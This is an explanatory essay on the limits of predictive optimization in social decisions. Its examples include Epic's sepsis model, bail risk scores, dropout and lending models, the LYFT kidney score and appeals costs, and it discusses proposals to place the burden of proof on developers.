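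Wang and colleagues use a hospital tool to show that a model can perform much worse in use than its developer claims. Epic, a large American health technology company, sold hospitals a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Early treatment can save lives. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but outside researchers who tested the model in 2021 measured 0.63. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* adds that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

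Wang and colleagues write that Epic then stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. But Wong, Currey and colleagues report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025. They tested its successor, which Epic released in 2022 and each hospital system can adjust to its own records. Across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, the new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

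Better engineering therefore helped. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, because the condition is rare. That threshold was a score of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so the same score would not have suited both.

The model also rescores each patient every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once. When every score counts, the AUC is 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

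Sepsis is a biological process, so the example is weak support for the claim that social outcomes cannot be predicted. It is much better support for testing a model independently in each place where it will be used.

### Accurate forecasts and bad decisions

A school that offers tutoring needs to know whom tutoring would help, but a dropout model estimates how likely each student is to drop out. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who will probably drop out because he is moving to another city. Suppose his chance of dropping out is 60%, and tutoring would lower it to 58%. A classmate who is struggling with the work has a 40% chance, which tutoring would lower to 25%. The model ranks him above her, although tutoring would help her far more.

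*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) sets out the general problem. Write w for the benefit a person gets from help, x for her record, d(x) for the decision (1 to help and 0 otherwise) and α for the share of people the institution can afford to help. The institution wants to

maximise E[w · d(x)] subject to E[d(x)] ≤ α

The best rule is to help the people with the highest expected benefit, E[w | x]. A dropout score instead estimates the chance of dropping out, P(Y = 1 | x). Choosing whom to help by that score is best only if the people at greatest risk also gain the most from help.

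A decision based on a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose a lender's model gives a group of borrowers a 20% chance of default when the true figure at the ordinary interest rate is 10%. The lender charges them more interest, some can no longer keep up with the payments, and 20% default. The records now seem to confirm the forecast, although it was wrong when the lender made it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes the same danger in medicine and recommends paying less attention to predictive performance and more to changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

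Wang and colleagues accept that methods for estimating what an intervention does could help. But these methods need experiments or further assumptions, often separately for each institution, and a lender may wait years to learn who defaults. Predictive optimization is appealing partly because it needs only existing records. Their claim about engineering is therefore only that a developer who repairs this flaw loses much of what made the product cheap and easy to sell.

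### Gaming a kidney score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with Life Years from Transplant (LYFT), a proposed American score for allocating donated kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting a transplant, so the score would have given people with kidney disease less reason to protect their kidneys.

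That was one reason the proposal failed, and the score's limited accuracy (an AUC of 0.68) was another. Since the score was never used, nobody knows whether patients would have responded to the incentive, but it seems doubtful that many would have let their kidneys fail for a better place in the queue.

Other scores are easier to manipulate. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and a defendant can guess which answer looks better. Job applicants fill their résumés with words from the job description. People who know such tricks gain an advantage, so the resulting errors are not random.

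A developer can choose inputs that are hard to fake, such as bank records of past payments. Some efforts to raise a score are also welcome, because a borrower who pays off debts to do so may become more able to repay. The inputs safest from manipulation are facts that nobody can change, but a score built on them, such as Louisiana's TIGER, gives people no way to improve it.

### What real appeals would cost

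Wang and colleagues consider a decision contestable only if there is an explanation, access to the data and details of the model, and a usable way to have the decision reviewed and corrected. None of the eight systems seemed to meet this standard. In Allegheny County a glitch gave some families the wrong scores, and they could not object because they did not know about it.

The promised savings depend on keeping people out of the process. Upstart advertised that 73% of its loans were fully automated, and Velogica advertised that humans handled fewer than 5% of applications. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes how vendors sell full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

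An invented example shows how much appeals matter. Let c be the staff time needed to decide an application by hand, r the share of applicants refused, a the share of those who appeal, and k the staff time for each appeal. Then

time saved per application = c − r · a · k

Suppose a decision by hand takes 30 minutes, the model refuses half the applicants, and each appeal takes two hours. Automation then saves 27 minutes per application if 5% of those refused appeal, but 6 minutes if 40% do.

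Staff would also have to hear appeals if people made the decisions, so the formula overstates the extra cost of automation. But life insurers have found appeals harder to resolve when there is no human decision-maker to explain the original decision. Automation can still save money after the cost of appeals, as the 5% case shows. A low appeal rate may mean that the decisions are good or that refused applicants don't know how to object, and the institution saves the same amount either way.

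### Who has to prove what

In the abstract of the February 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the 2024 journal version, they wrote instead that the problems with predictive optimization "cause it to fail on its own terms", a claim they had already made in the draft's introduction.

Calling a system illegitimate means that an institution has no right to exercise power through it. The draft adopted no full theory of legitimacy and required only that systems meet their stated goals of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The journal wording says directly that systems fail to meet these goals. That claim is easier to test, but also easier to refute, because a single system that met its goals would be an exception.

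The practical proposal did not change. Wang and colleagues would require developers, and the institutions that use their tools, to show that the tools are not harmful, and would stop those who cannot. At present, critics have to show that each tool does harm, often without access to its data. Wang and colleagues also offer 27 questions, grouped by flaw, that advocates and journalists can put to developers, though the questions have no legal force.

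The standard of proof would depend on the stakes. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday needs little justification. A court that uses predictions to jail people would need more, because the harm is severe and defendants cannot choose another court.

### When a forecast is enough

In 2015 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and several co-authors argued that many policy problems call only for a prediction. Their example was someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who needs to know whether it will rain but not what causes rain. With U for the benefit, a for the action and Y for the outcome, the effect of changing the action is

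dU/da = ∂U/∂a + (∂U/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂a)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which may depend on Y, as an umbrella's value depends on the weather. The second is the effect of the action on Y. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, so the second term is zero and a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one.

Their main application was hip and knee replacement. A patient who dies within a year of the operation has gone through surgery and a painful recovery for little benefit. They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients would prevent 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died within the year.

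Wang and colleagues object that nearly 80% of the postponements would rest on a wrong prediction. The figure is correct, but it is a poor test if the number of operations is fixed. Some patients must then wait, and if they were chosen at random, an even larger share of them would have lived. Their better objection is that survival does not fully measure benefit. A patient may survive with severe complications, and some patients would accept a high risk for a chance of pain relief. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem as simple as the umbrella problem, which has one obvious action and one obvious benefit.

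### Judges and bail algorithms

An American judge setting bail must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the law tells her to consider what he would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated a policy that made this choice by predicted risk. According to the 2018 figures that Narayanan quotes, the policy could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail could fall too. The judges seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative.

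These results are a serious problem for the claim that predictive optimization fails on its own terms. The simulated policy was more accurate than the judges and reduced a racial disparity. The results also fit experiments by Lin and colleagues in which statistical tools ranked people by risk better than volunteers did when both had detailed information.

It was a simulation, however, and the researchers had to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges can also ignore a score. Narayanan reports that after Kentucky introduced risk scores, judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in more racially mixed urban counties. White defendants therefore gained more overall, although Black and white defendants in the same county gained equally. In another study he cites, 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently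 because they had information it lacked.

Risk scores have had mixed results in practice. Pretrial jailing in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state adopted them, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, but such reforms often coincide with others, so it is hard to tell whether the scores caused the drop. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool built on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, has also been used in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data. Wang and colleagues write that its thresholds led to too much detention there.

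The simulation also does not show how dangerous a defendant should be before a judge jails him. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. A survey about imagined choices cannot settle the question, but it suggests that it is better to use the algorithm to jail fewer people than to prevent more crime at the same jailing rate.

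Predictive tools sometimes help the people they score. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the whole advising programme, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue that public spending on such algorithms can have an infinite return, partly because one model can serve many places. An infinite return here means that the policy costs the government nothing on balance. The argument is strong where a model works equally well everywhere, but Epic's original sepsis model did not.

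### Written rules and human judgment

Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argued in 2022 that critics should compare algorithms with the rules agencies would otherwise use. Officials typically give priority to a few categories of people, such as veterans or families below an income limit. Johnson and Zhang found that priorities for American housing vouchers mixed several aims, including rewarding the "deserving" poor, favouring local residents and meeting health needs. Agencies rarely state their goals precisely or test whether the categories serve them, and interest groups lobby to add their own members. Two nearly identical families can also receive different treatment under a fixed income limit.

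Wang and colleagues accept much of this but deny that prediction is the only remedy. Agencies could test their rules, and simple formulas that staff can calculate by hand often predict about as well as machine learning. They also cite the first COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States, when states gave priority by age, occupation and medical condition. This allowed states to reward health workers for the risks they had taken. People could understand the order, argue about it and estimate when their turn would come.

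Using categories can lead to more deaths, though. Narayanan cites a study arguing that vaccinating the most socially active people first would save vastly more lives than starting with the oldest. He adds that this policy could encourage people to mix more, and that society may owe protection to the frail. Officials can use prediction to draw up categories, as they did when they chose age because it strongly predicts death from COVID-19. An advantage of an age category is that the affected person can prove she belongs to it with a birth certificate.

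Defenders of algorithms also reply that human decisions are inconsistent, biased and often impossible to challenge. Wang and colleagues concede most of this too. When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers it knew to be biased. If only algorithms have to prove their worth, an untested human process stays in place by default. Putting the burden of proof on developers is easier to defend if they have to show an improvement on the realistic alternative, and if the institution also has to measure that alternative.

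Wang and colleagues do say that a flawed system may be legitimate when every alternative would cause other serious harm. One alternative they propose is a partial lottery, in which an institution sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among those who meet it. This suits college places and research grants, where nobody can reliably predict who will do best, but they doubt that it suits bail.

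### Judging the whole institution

All four authors also contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, which more than 30 researchers first posted in July 2025. It treats introducing a model as a policy change, and recommends measuring how the model alters officials' decisions and what then happens to people. Under this approach, an agency would have to ask whether the money for the model would do more good elsewhere.

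Suppose a college can afford to tutor 100 students, and tutoring raises each student's chance of graduating by 10 percentage points, which produces about 10 extra graduates. A better model might find 100 students who would gain 11 points each, for about 11 extra graduates. If the money spent on the model instead paid for 20 more places, and those students also gained 10 points each, there would be about 12 extra graduates.

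Narayanan similarly argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because fairness belongs to the whole system of rules, officials and appeals. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, he points out, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they had not committed. He also objects that bias audits let hiring vendors avoid the question of whether their products work. One German hiring product gave an applicant a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the applicant's video.

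The phrase "category error" is too strong if it implies that a model's error rates don't matter. A comparison by race revealed the fault in the health score. Narayanan considers such statistics useful for diagnosis but objects to treating them as the goal.

He also suggests a way to reduce the cost of appeals. Software could explain a decision to the person concerned, correct her record when she supplies documents, and pass unusual cases to a human. He wrote in August 2025 that such systems were not close, but that judgment may soon be out of date as language models improve. If the systems became reliable, they would remove much of the conflict between letting people contest decisions and making decisions efficiently.

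### Inferences about the present

The definition of predictive optimization covers only future outcomes. It therefore excludes personality scores, which describe applicants as they are now, and fraud scores, because a benefit claim is already right or wrong when the model scores it. Wang and colleagues still use the Dutch childcare benefit scandal to illustrate the lack of contestability, even though the tax authority's model classified claims that parents had already made. They explain that their definition describes an ideal type, and that their criticisms apply more strongly the more closely a system resembles it.

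Most of the flaws also apply to fraud models, which can have the wrong target, learn from unrepresentative cases, make more errors about one group than another and leave people unable to object. Even an accurate flag can lead to a bad decision, as happened with the Dutch repayment demands.

Predicting a person's future has different limits from checking a present fact. An official can check a childcare claim today, but a school has to wait years to check a forecast of graduation. A personality score is harder to check than either, because no later event will show whether it was right.

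*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* avoids this gap by including "latent" outcomes, present qualities that nobody can observe directly. A regulator who adopted Wang and colleagues' narrower definition would require evidence from a lender that forecasts default, but not from Humantic or Crystal for their personality scores.
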